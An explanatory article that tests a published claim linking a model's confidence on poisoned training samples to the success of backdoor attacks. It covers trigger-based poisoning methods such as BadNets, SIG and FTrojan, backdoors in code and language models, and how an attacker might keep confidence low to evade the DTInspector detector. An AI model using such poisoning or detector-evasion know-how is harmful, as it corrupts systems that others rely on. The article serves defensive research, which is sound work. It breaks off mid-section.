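# How confident predictions on poisoned training samples relate to backdoor attack success

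## What is being claimed about confidence and backdoor success?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters a small number of a machine-learning model's training samples so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choice whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on images in which some stop signs had a small sticker and were labeled as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a yellow square, the detector was almost as accurate on unaltered signs as one trained only on unaltered images (89.3% against 90.0%). The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign.

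Five years later, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Confidence Matters* that the trigger in such attacks usually works reliably on new inputs only if the trained model is highly confident in its predictions on the altered training samples. If they are right, someone who holds the training data might be able to notice a backdoor without having seen the trigger. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how "confident" and "reliably" are defined.

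### A patch in the corner of the picture

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Researchers normally train on 50,000, 5,000 per class, and test on the other 10,000. Suppose an attacker takes 250 training images that do not show airplanes, adds a 4-by-4-pixel patch to the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The patch is the trigger, "airplane" is the target label, and the 250 altered images are the poisoned samples. A victim then trains a classifier on the whole training set as usual. Afterwards, the attacker adds the patch to a new photograph of a frog, making it a triggered input, and hopes the model classifies it as "airplane".

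The classifier computes one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. If "airplane" scores 5, "frog" scores 2 and the other eight classes score 0, "airplane" gets a probability of about 0.91 and "frog" about 0.05. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the target label.

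Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single sample is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training label. The training label of a poisoned frog image is "airplane", so its loss is $-\ln p_{\text{airplane}}$. This loss falls as confidence rises, so low loss on a poisoned sample is equivalent to high confidence in its training label. The loss is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99.

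The usual measure of whether the attack worked is the attack success rate, or ASR. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

where $x$ is a test image with true label $y$, $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, $f$ gives the model's answer and $t$ is the target label. In the running example this is the share of the 9,000 test images without airplanes that the model calls airplanes once they carry the patch. The condition $y \neq t$ keeps out the 1,000 real airplanes. With them in the count, a perfect model without any backdoor would already score 10%.

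ASR depends only on the model's top prediction. A frog image classified as an airplane with probability 0.40, the highest of any class, counts as much as one classified as an airplane with probability 0.99. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a stricter rule suited to face recognition, accepting a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85. Because their rule makes confidence on triggered inputs part of the definition of success, testing whether confidence and success are related at all requires ASR without a confidence threshold.

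An attacker also wants the victim to notice nothing, so papers report benign accuracy, the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It tends to fall very little. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a corner patch on CIFAR-10 reached an ASR of 96.34%, while benign accuracy fell from 85.85% to 85.05%. High success rates don't require a deep network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports rates between 0.97 and 1.00 on two datasets of small greyscale images, for models as simple as logistic regression.

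The amount of poison is measured by the poison count or the poisoning rate. The poison count is the number of poisoned samples, which is 250 in the example. The poisoning rate is that count as a share of the whole training set, so 250 out of 50,000, or 0.5%. Some authors instead quote the share within one class, which is easy to confuse with the poisoning rate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls this the class poisoning ratio. In the example, relabelling brings the number of samples marked "airplane" up to 5,250, so the class poisoning ratio is 250 out of 5,250, or 4.8%. Turner and colleagues poison 6% of a class in CIFAR-10, which is 300 images and a poisoning rate of only 0.6%.

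### Confidence on which images?

One can measure a model's confidence in the target label on the 250 poisoned samples or on new photographs that carry the patch. Gu and colleagues reported 95% confidence on a stop sign with a Post-it note, which is a triggered input. Wang and co-authors infer success on triggered inputs from confidence on poisoned samples.

Training directly raises the model's confidence on the poisoned samples because they are in the training set with the label "airplane". The loss doesn't include future frogs with patches, so the effect carries over to them only if the model became confident by relying on the patch. It could have become confident in at least two other ways. A large network might memorise the 250 images individually, or the label might be correct, so that the model can predict it from the content of the picture.

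Turner and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the latter route. They kept the corner patch but put it only on images that already belonged to the target class, with their labels unchanged. The attack mostly failed: even with 1,250 patched images, a quarter of the class, only one of the ten classes passed an ASR of 50%. When they reproduced the ordinary attack, with wrong labels, about 75 images were enough for a high success rate. Their explanation is that a model can recognise a correctly labelled airplane as an airplane, patch or no patch, and so has little reason to connect the patch with the label. Such a model could be as confident as one likes on its poisoned samples and still ignore the trigger on a frog. (The confidence is an inference here. What they measured is the failure of the attack.)

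When an image of a frog is mislabelled, its content conflicts with the label, and the patch is the easiest feature for the model to use to predict that label. In that case, high confidence on the poisoned samples is much better evidence that the trigger works.

### Where the claim comes from

The 2022 preprint claims that "an effective backdoor attack usually requires high prediction confidence on the poisoned training samples". The peer-reviewed version, *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. Its abstract makes the claim comparative, saying that to reach a high ASR with little poisoned data, attacks usually produce models with "statistically higher prediction confidences on the poisoned samples". The body of the paper specifies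 that the comparison is with clean samples that carry the same label. Both versions offer a theorem and experiments in support of the claim, and both use it as the basis for a backdoor detector, DTInspector.

The claim comes with a threat model, a set of assumptions about what each side can do. The attacker chooses a trigger, adds it to some samples and releases them, for instance on web pages from which the victim collects data. The attacker cannot see the model or interfere with its training, which is what "black-box" means in the later title. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also let the attacker tune the poisoning rate to keep confidence down. The defender has both the training data and the trained model, and needs no extra clean data.

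This setting is narrower than the one in which backdoor research began. Gu and colleagues considered a user who outsources all training to a malicious company, which may change the training procedure or even set the network's weights by hand. That user may never see the poisoned samples, and so cannot measure the model's confidence on them. An attacker who runs the training could also choose a loss function that keeps confidence low. Wang and colleagues exclude recent attacks that require control of the training process, and the claim should not be extended to them.

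Their experiments use six families of attack. Five are in the preprint, and the AAAI version adds FTrojan. Some are clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned sample keeps its correct label.

- BadNets: a small patch of fixed pixels in a corner, with the labels changed to the target label.
- TrojanNN: a trigger computed by reverse engineering from an already trained network, which the attacker then fine-tunes on substitute inputs, as Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, summarise it.
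- Label-consistent: images of the target class, slightly distorted so that their content is harder to recognise, plus a patch, with the labels unchanged; this is the remedy that Turner and colleagues found for their failed baseline.
- SIG: a faint brightness ramp or wave over whole images of the target class, with the labels unchanged, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*.
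- Refool: natural-looking reflections, as if from a window pane, on images of the target class, with the labels unchanged, also from Liu and colleagues.
- FTrojan: a faint change to an image's mid- and high-frequency components that spreads over the whole picture, from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, a paper with the same first author as the claim.

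They also test three variants of BadNets: one that poisons images from only one source class, one with three triggers for one target label, and one with three triggers for three target labels.

In their AAAI paper, Wang and colleagues list TrojanNN among the black-box attacks they tested, but a few pages later they list it among attacks that need no access to the training data. Their preprint describes all the tested attacks as poisoning the training data and gives TrojanNN a square trigger of the same size and position as the BadNets patch. They therefore probably tested a poisoning version of TrojanNN, in which case the result is not evidence about the original attack.

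The clean-label attacks, SIG and Refool, matter more for the claim. Under these attacks, a poisoned image labeled "airplane" still shows an airplane, so part of the model's confidence in it may have nothing to do with the trigger. A confidence of, say, 0.95 on poisoned samples is therefore weaker evidence of a working backdoor than it would be under BadNets. Barni and colleagues note that it is hard to train a network to rely on a signal it does not need, so the attacker has to poison more samples. In their tests on handwritten digits, attack success fell rapidly once fewer than a fifth of the target class carried the signal.

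### Four readings

One can take "usually requires high confidence" in at least four ways, and sentences in the two papers lend support to each of them.

- Correlation: confidence on poisoned samples and ASR rise together, for instance as the attacker adds more poison.
- Sufficiency: if the model is highly confident on the poisoned samples, the trigger will work on new inputs. The papers lean this way when they write that attacks need the confidence "so as to ensure" a high ASR.
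- Necessity: if the trigger works reliably on new inputs, the model must be highly confident on the poisoned samples. This is the literal sense of "requires".
- Comparison: the model is more confident on poisoned samples than on clean samples with the same label. This is the wording of the AAAI abstract.

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another. Sufficiency and necessity are converses, and the patched but correctly labelled airplanes count against sufficiency but not against necessity. A correlation might hold only because extra poison raises both confidence and attack success, in which case an attacker who lowered confidence some other way would not have to give up any success. Comparison and necessity can also each hold without the other. If a network fits its entire training set almost perfectly, clean and poisoned airplanes both get probabilities near 1, so confidence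 on the poisoned samples is high but hardly higher than on anything else. In a poorly fitted network, the clean airplanes might average 0.5 and the poisoned samples 0.6, which satisfies the comparison even though 0.6 is not high confidence.

Different readings of the claim matter to defenders and attackers. A defender who does not know which samples are poisoned, and sorts each label's samples by confidence hoping the poisoned ones rank highest, relies on the comparison. An attacker who wants to lower confidence without losing the backdoor needs to know whether high confidence is necessary for the backdoor to work.

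The other terms in the claim are loose too. Wang and colleagues raise the poisoning rate in their main experiments until ASR passes 95%, but when they discuss attackers who try to keep confidence low, they count an attack as effective from about 70%. They set no threshold for "high" confidence. In both papers they write "usually", which makes the claim one about frequency, so a single counterexample does not refute it. It is less clear which set of attacks "usually" refers to. Six published attacks are not a random sample of what an attacker might do, and an attacker who knows about the rule will look for exceptions.

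## How confident must a model be for the trigger to work, and why does training make it so confident?

If the claim means that a backdoor needs high confidence to work, it has to specify how high, and the definitions alone give part of the answer. The confidence a model needs on a triggered input depends on how its probabilities are turned into an output. It ranges from just above 0.1 for a ten-class image classifier to more than 0.99 per word for some language models.

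### When the most probable class wins

If the classifier returns its most probable class, as Wang and colleagues assume in their proof, the trigger works whenever the target class gets a probability above 1/2, because the probabilities of the other classes then add up to less than 1/2. A much lower probability can also be enough. For example, if the target class is "airplane" and an image of a frog with the patch gets a probability of 0.19 for "airplane" and 0.09 for each of the nine other classes, the classifier returns "airplane" and the attack succeeds.

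The outcome depends on the margin, which is the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Under softmax the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so

$$\text{margin} = z_t - \max_{k \neq t} z_k = \ln \frac{p_t}{\max_{k \neq t} p_k}$$

In the frog example the margin is $\ln(0.19/0.09)$, or about 0.75. If the model instead gave 0.45 to "airplane" and 0.55 to "frog", its confidence in the target label would be more than twice as high, but the margin would be −0.20 and the attack would fail.

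With $c$ classes, the model always predicts the target class when the target's probability is above 1/2, and never does when it is below $1/c$ (0.1 for ten classes, 0.001 for a thousand). Between these limits, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

### When the output is sampled

Language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many systems draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the attacker's output is a single token with a probability of 0.7, it appears 70% of the time. In this case, the expected attack success rate (ASR) equals the model's mean confidence in that token on triggered inputs, so the trigger is reliable only if that confidence is high.

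When tokens are sampled, longer outputs require much higher confidence per token. If the attacker wants a fixed string of 20 tokens, and each has probability $p$ given the earlier ones, the whole string appears with probability $p^{20}$. That is 36% at $p = 0.95$, 82% at 0.99 and 98% at 0.999. A 95% success rate requires about 0.997 per token. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces the full string every time even at 0.51 per token. With sampling, the same model would produce it about once in 700,000 attempts.

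Most systems also have a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. A temperature near 0 makes decoding almost greedy, and a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. If only one other token is possible at each step, a temperature of 1.2 lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.92, and the chance of producing all 20 tokens of a target output falls from 36% to 19%.

There is some evidence of this in models that write short summaries of program code. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the claim, trained such models to answer a trigger in the code with one fixed sentence. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 lowered ASR, and nearly halved it for some triggers on CodeT5. Even letting the model draw from its two most probable tokens,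 instead of always taking the top one, lowered ASR considerably.

They also tried top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value. At 0.9 this behaved like greedy decoding, because the target token alone had a probability above 0.9 and so was the only candidate. Per-token probabilities a little over 0.9 would fit all of these observations, since 0.93 compounded over a dozen tokens is only 42%. (That is a reconstruction; these results don't include the probabilities themselves.)

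Sampling does not always hurt the attacker. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 language models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones and found a mean ASR of 38.4% under greedy decoding and 38.9% when sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Their attack has no trigger in the usual sense. Any task of a chosen kind, such as writing a poem from a title, activates it, and it succeeds if a chosen word like "Guatemala" appears anywhere in the text. The word doesn't need a high probability at any one position, because it has many chances to appear. With five independent chances at 0.3 each, the probability that it appears at least once is 83%. The chances in a real poem aren't independent, but the example shows why sampling can affect a fixed string and a single word so differently. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning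 Models* (2026), four backdoors also remained active at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, although a backdoor can stay active and still lose some of its success rate.

Wang and colleagues' claim is about image classifiers that return the top class, and the rest of the argument assumes that rule.

### What low loss guarantees, and what success does not

When such a classifier fails to return the target label, some other class has at least as high a probability. The target's probability is then at most 1/2, and its cross-entropy loss at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693. So every failure contributes at least 0.693 to the total loss, and a low average leaves room for only a few failures. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which says that if a quantity is never negative and averages $L$, the share of cases in which it reaches $a$ or more is at most $L/a$. For any set of images with mean loss $L$ on the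 target label,

$$\text{share classified as the target} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

A mean loss of 0.05 guarantees 92.8%.

The same reasoning works for mean confidence $m$. Each failure falls short of full confidence by at least 1/2, while the average shortfall is $1 - m$, so at most $2(1-m)$ of the images can be failures:

$$\text{share classified as the target} \;\geq\; 2m - 1$$

A mean confidence of 0.95 in the target class guarantees that the model assigns at least 90% of the images to that class, while a mean of 0.75 guarantees only half. No tighter bound follows from the mean alone. If the model is certain of the target class for nine images in ten, and for the tenth gives it just under 1/2 and one other class just over 1/2, the mean is just under 0.95 and the share is exactly 90%.

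An outlier can weaken the first guarantee, which uses mean loss, much more than the second, which uses mean confidence. Suppose the model has almost no loss on 249 of the 250 poisoned images in the running example, but its confidence on the last is one in a million. The loss on that image is 13.8, which raises the mean loss by 0.055 and lowers the first guarantee by 8 percentage points. Mean confidence falls by only 0.004, which lowers the second guarantee by less than one point.

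Each guarantee covers only the images on which the loss or confidence was measured. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with a corner patch on CIFAR-10, mean confidence on the poisoned samples was 0.95 when ASR reached 85%. If that figure is the mean probability of the target label, the model classified at least 90% of the poisoned training samples as the target, at least five percentage points more than for new triggered images. If it is instead the mean probability of the model's top class, a poisoned frog confidently classified as a frog would also raise the mean, and the 90% figure would not follow.

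A backdoor can work without high confidence. Suppose the target class is "airplane", and the model gives every triggered image a probability of 0.11 for that class and just under 0.099 for each of the nine others. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100%, but the mean loss is 2.21, barely below the 2.30 that equal probabilities would give. With ten classes, an ASR of 100% guarantees only that mean confidence in the target class is above 0.1. If models with working backdoors are in fact nearly always confident, the reason must therefore lie in how people train them, not in the definitions.

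### Why training goes past the point of success

Training changes a model in small steps that lower the loss. For cross-entropy, the rate at which the loss changes with the target label's score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = -(1 - p_t)$$

so each poisoned sample pushes the target's score upwards with a strength of $1 - p_t$. At a probability of 0.51 the attack already succeeds on that image, but the push is still 0.49, about half its maximum. It shrinks to 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and to 0.01 at 0.99, and it never quite reaches zero. Nothing happens to it at the point where the target label overtakes its last rival.

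This holds for ordinary "one-hot" labels, which put all the probability on a single class. If a label instead put 0.8 on "airplane" and the rest on other classes, training would stop raising the model's probability for "airplane" once it reached 0.8.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that when a model can fit its data without error, cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the model's weights grow without limit. In practice, training stops after a fixed time and often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Confidence therefore levels off, but usually far above what the top-class rule needs.

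So far this applies to any training sample the model fits, including a clean photograph of an airplane, but the trigger has further advantages. The 250 poisoned images in the running example show frogs, trucks, ships and other objects against varied backgrounds, and the patch is the only thing they reliably share. Each image therefore pushes the weights that respond to the patch in the same direction. Pushes of equal strength from 250 images add up to 250 when they all point the same way, compared with typically about $\sqrt{250}$, or 16, when their directions are unrelated. Thousands of correctly labeled frogs also push the model away from classifying frog-like things as airplanes, whereas no clean image contains the patch, so nothing pushes the model away from using it.

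Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, where they analyze why a simple network learns a trigger so quickly. Gradients from the trigger add up across a batch of training images, while those from varied benign features partly cancel.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels easily but has nothing to do with the intended task, and shortcut learning is when a model relies on such a feature instead of the intended ones. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as a shortcut to the target label, and their detector depends on this. Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by adding a two-layer branch to a deeper network and training both together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. In the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the shallow branch had a higher ASR and a lower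 benign accuracy than the deep one under all five attacks they tried. A trigger seems simple enough for a very small network to learn, while telling a frog from a deer takes more capacity. The test was slightly biased towards this result, because they gave the shallow branch a mechanism for concentrating on conspicuous regions of the image. They also note that the difference is temporary, since the deep branch learns the backdoor too if training continues.

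Two results from versions of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack fit this explanation. When they applied the usual random flips and crops to the training images, which move the corner patch or cut it off, the attack became essentially ineffective. When they put the patch in all four corners, so that every flipped or cropped image still showed it, the attack worked better than it had without flips and crops. Separately, when they poisoned every training image of the target class, the model learned the patch, neglected the images' content, and failed on that entire class whenever the patch was missing.

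The strength of the push also explains why their earlier attempt, which patched correctly labeled images without distorting them, failed. If the model already gives a patched airplane a 0.95 probability of being an airplane because it looks like one, the image pushes the patch's weights with a strength of only 0.05. A patched frog labeled as an airplane, which the model still takes for a frog, pushes with a strength close to 1. The attacker would need about twenty times as many patched airplanes as mislabeled frogs to get the same effect early in training.

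The model can fit poisoned samples very quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 using nine different attacks. The average loss on poisoned samples fell faster than the loss on clean samples under all nine attacks, and under six it was almost zero after two epochs. The bound above implies that, in those six cases, the model was by then assigning nearly all the poisoned samples to the target label. Training lasts much longer than two epochs (Zhu and colleagues use 200 for their baseline attacks), so if the loss stays low, the trigger works on the poisoned samples for nearly the whole run.

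However, a poisoning rate of 10% is high, amounting to 5,000 images, twenty times as many as in the running example. Even at that rate, as Li and colleagues point out, the averages may hide individual poisoned samples with a high loss. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also found that models learned poisoned samples quickly in most cases. But it reports exceptions for BadNets, where the loss fell more slowly on poisoned samples than on clean ones and ASR still ended up high. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it found that each poisoned sample had a strong effect on the updates, but there were too few of them to dominate. Fast learning is thus a common by-product of a strong shortcut, but a backdoor can succeed without it. Overshooting requires only that training continue after the trigger has started to work.

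### A toy model

A small calculation shows how confidence and ASR can rise together and still come apart. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are only two labels, "airplane" and "frog". On a photograph of a frog without the trigger, the score for "frog" exceeds the score for "airplane" by an amount $C$, the contrary evidence, which varies from photograph to photograph according to a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The trigger adds a fixed amount $w$ to the score for "airplane". The margin is then $w - C$, and

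$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[C < w], \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w - C)}}$$

| Score added by the trigger, $w$ | ASR | Mean confidence on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.84 |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 0.97 |

Both columns follow from $w$, so an experimenter who varied $w$ would find them strongly correlated. But ASR reaches its ceiling first, because it depends only on whether the margin is positive. At $w = 6$ the average margin is already two standard deviations above zero, so very few photographs have a negative margin. High confidence on a single image requires a larger margin, about 3 for a confidence of 0.95 and about 4.6 for 0.99. Between $w = 6$ and $w = 8$, ASR rises by only two points, while mean confidence rises by 13. An ASR of 95%, the level that Wang and colleagues aimed for in most of their experiments, corresponds to a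 mean confidence of about 0.80.

The toy model also shows how conservative the Markov bound is. At $w = 6$, the bound gives a minimum ASR of less than 70%, while the true ASR is 98%.

Suppose we now double every score in the model, so that the trigger adds 12 and the contrary evidence has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. No margin changes sign, so ASR stays at 98%, but mean confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.93. Longer training can have this effect because the weights keep growing even after the model fits the data. Part of a backdoored model's high confidence may therefore come from the overall scale of its scores, which does not make the attack more successful.

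An attacker who could stop training at $w = 6$ would have a reliable trigger at moderate confidence. In the claim's setting, however, only the victim controls training, and the push at $w = 6$ is still 0.16 on average, so $w$ keeps rising. Its final value depends on the length of training, the weight decay and the number of poisoned samples. This makes the necessity reading plausible in practice. With ordinary labels and a normal training run, a trigger strong enough to work on new images will usually have been trained to high confidence as well. This pattern depends on how models are usually trained, and could fail if they were trained differently.

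### From poisoned samples to new images

The toy model treats poisoned samples and triggered inputs as alike, but training acts only on the poisoned samples. The two can differ if the model memorises the poisoned samples. Suppose the patch contributes only 3, and the model has learned enough detail about each poisoned image to add another 5. On the poisoned samples the total is 8, so mean confidence is 0.97 and the model classifies nearly all of them as airplanes. A new frog image with the patch gets only the 3, so ASR is 16%. The bounds still hold, because they guarantee success only on the poisoned samples.

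Under most attacks, the model should rely more on the patch than on memorised images, because every poisoned sample trains it to use the patch, while the details of one frog affect the weights only when that image comes up. The patch's advantage is smaller when there are very few poisoned samples.

The capacity to memorise can hinder the attacker, but a backdoor also depends on it. A model that could only just fit its clean data would have no room for an extra rule about patches. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj, 2021) builds a theory on this idea and defines a "memorization capacity" that measures how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors. Under this theory, no successful backdoor attack exists in some natural settings. The same spare capacity lets a model fit mislabelled frogs one by one or learn the backdoor, so knowing a model's capacity isn't enough to tell which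 of the two it has learned.

If the trigger is known, researchers can test whether the model relies on it or has memorised the poisoned images by removing the trigger and measuring the loss again. If the model has memorised the images, the loss should stay low. Turner and colleagues ran this test during training on 300 poisoned images of automobiles. With the trigger patch, the loss was about as low as on clean images and often lower, but without it the loss remained high throughout training, so the model's confidence on those images came from the trigger.

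Passing this check doesn't guarantee a high ASR, because the poisoned samples may contain less contrary evidence than new images do. Turner and colleagues saw this when they covered poisoned images with random noise before adding the patch. A little noise improved the attack, but heavy noise made it ineffective. They suggest that when an image has hardly any recognisable content, the model can fit it with only a weak association between patch and label, and a clear picture of something else then outweighs that association. In the toy model, a patch worth 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 on images with zero contrary evidence, but an ASR of 16% on ordinary frogs.

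An attacker can also make the trigger stronger after training. Turner and colleagues trained models on a barely visible version of the patch, at about 6% of its full contrast, and tested them with the fully visible one. Wherever the faint patch had achieved an ASR above 20%, the fully visible patch raised it to essentially 100%. Both tests used the same model, trained on the same poisoned samples, so its confidence on those samples was also the same.

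## What does the theorem offered for the claim prove?

Wang and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit on how much worse a backdoored model does on clean data. The theorem doesn't involve attack success rate (ASR), so they need an extra step of interpretation to reach their claim, and that step fails on simple examples. Except where a paper is named, the objections here are original analysis, not published findings.

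### The statement

The theorem compares the best model for clean data, $g^*$, with the best model for poisoned data, $g_a^*$. "Best" means lowest risk. The risk $R(g)$ is the average cross-entropy loss of a model $g$ over the whole population of clean images, not only those in the training set. Write $\ell(g(x), z)$ for the loss on image $x$ when its label is $z$. If an attacker changes the labels of a share $a_z$ of the images in each class $z$ to the target label $t$, training instead aims to minimise

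$$R_a(g) = \sum_z p(z)\; \mathbb{E}\left[a_z\,\ell(g(X), t) + (1-a_z)\,\ell(g(X), z) \mid Y = z\right]$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of class $z$ in the population and the average is over images $X$ whose true label $Y$ is $z$. In the running example, if the 250 poisoned images come evenly from the nine classes other than "airplane", $a_z$ is 250 out of 45,000, or 0.56%. The same $X$ appears in both terms, with no trigger added in the first. Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger changes an image so little that they can leave it out.

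Theorem 1 is about an effective black-box attack "that does not change the prediction of clean data". With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(g_a^*) - R(g^*) \;\leq\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + 2\sum_z a_z \sum_{x_i \in D_z} \left|\ell(g^*(x_i), z) - \ell(g_a^*(x_i), t)\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples, $M$ is the largest value the loss can take, and $D_z$ is the set of poisoned samples whose original label was $z$. The remaining symbol, $\mathfrak{R}_n$, is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a class of models is. To define it, toss a coin for each training sample and find the model whose losses best match the tosses, high for heads and low for tails:

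$$\mathfrak{R}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_g \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell(g(x_i), y_i)\right]$$

where $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails, and $y_i$ is the label of sample $i$. A class that contains a single model has a complexity of zero, because its losses can't adapt to the tosses.

Confidence enters the theorem only through the last term, which compares the clean model's loss on "frog" with the backdoored model's loss on "airplane" for each poisoned frog. Wang and colleagues take a larger gap on the left-hand side to indicate "the possibility of higher ASR". They conclude that a highly effective attack is less likely when there are few poisoned samples and confidence in a sample's label is about the same before and after poisoning.

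### How the proof works

The proof is in the appendix of the 2022 preprint. It uses two averages over the training set: $\hat R$, the average loss with the true labels, and $\hat R_a$, the average loss with the attacker's labels. It then goes from one risk to the other in four steps:

$$R(g_a^*) - R(g^*) \leq |R(g_a^*) - \hat R(g_a^*)| + |\hat R(g_a^*) - \hat R_a(g_a^*)| + |\hat R_a(g_a^*) - \hat R(g^*)| + |\hat R(g^*) - R(g^*)|$$

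This is the triangle inequality, which holds for any numbers. The outer two steps compare a model's average loss on the population with that on a sample. A standard result bounds each by $2\mathfrak{R}_n + M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, which gives the first two terms of the theorem.

The two middle steps involve the attack. The second step keeps the backdoored model and changes the labels of the poisoned samples from true to target. The third changes both the model and the labels. Wang and colleagues assume that the two models agree on clean samples, so only the poisoned samples contribute to the third step. Each middle step contributes one copy of the last term, which gives that term its factor of 2.

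The confidence term appears because the proof compares the backdoored model's loss on correctly labeled images with the clean model's loss on the same kind of images by going through a third quantity, the backdoored model's loss on the poisoned training set. This third loss depends on how well the model fits the poisoned samples, but the difference between the first two does not. Comparing those two directly would give a difference close to zero, because the theorem assumes that the two models agree on clean data. The confidence term therefore doesn't establish a link between confidence on poisoned samples and the gap on the left-hand side.

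The terms unrelated to the attack are also very large for neural networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that many networks can fit random labels perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is about as large as possible and bounds of this type are trivial. For losses between 0 and $M$, a network that can fit any labels can have a loss near $M$ on every sample assigned heads and near 0 on every sample assigned tails, so $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is about $M/2$. The first term of the theorem is then about $2M$, but the gap on the left cannot exceed $M$, so the inequality holds for any two models, with or without a backdoor. A tighter estimate for a particular trained network might help, but *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that computing the complexity exactly is infeasible for current deep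 models.

(Cross-entropy has no largest value, so for $M$ to exist the probabilities need a floor. A floor of one in a million gives $M = 13.8$.)

### Extra loss on clean data is not attack success

An attacker who wants to stay hidden tries to keep the left-hand side of the theorem near zero. It is exactly zero if the backdoored model gives clean images the same probabilities as the clean model does, whether the trigger works on every new image or on none.

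Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 illustrate this. FTrojan, the frequency-based attack, lowered benign accuracy by 0.38 percentage points and reached an ASR of 99.95%. The corner patch lowered it by 0.80 points and reached 96.34%, and the label-consistent attack lowered it by 1.79 points and reached 96.12%. Attacks that lowered accuracy less had higher ASRs, which is the opposite of what we would expect from their interpretation. However, three attacks are too few to establish a trend, and accuracy is only a rough substitute for risk.

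There is also theory on how damage and success relate. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyze linear classifiers on two classes of artificial data. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to some training samples of one class and flips their labels, while the trigger used after training keeps a fixed strength. Clean accuracy depends on how well the learned weights line up with the difference between the classes, and ASR depends on how well they line up with the trigger. For squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the alignment with the trigger is approximately

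$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that don't depend on $\alpha$. This rises until $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. The alignment with the class difference rises throughout, because strongly marked poisoned samples are easy to fit and interfere less with the rest of the data.

Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a deep network, ResNet-18, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a poisoning rate of 5%. As the training trigger gets stronger, ASR rises while the damage to clean accuracy shrinks. After ASR peaks, both ASR and the damage fall. So even knowing the damage exactly isn't enough to infer ASR.

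The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the gap, so the gap can be small when the bound is large. Even if the gap measured ASR, the theorem could at most rule out some attacks when the bound is small. It could not show that high confidence on the poisoned samples makes an attack succeed.

### A successful attack with almost no difference in loss

Suppose the clean model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "frog" for an unaltered photograph of a frog, and the backdoored model assigns 0.97 to "airplane" for the same photograph with the patch. The backdoor works on this image, and with high confidence. The two losses are 0.020 and 0.030, so the image contributes a difference of only 0.01 to the last term. If all the poisoned samples give similar losses, an effective attack is unlikely under Wang and colleagues' interpretation.

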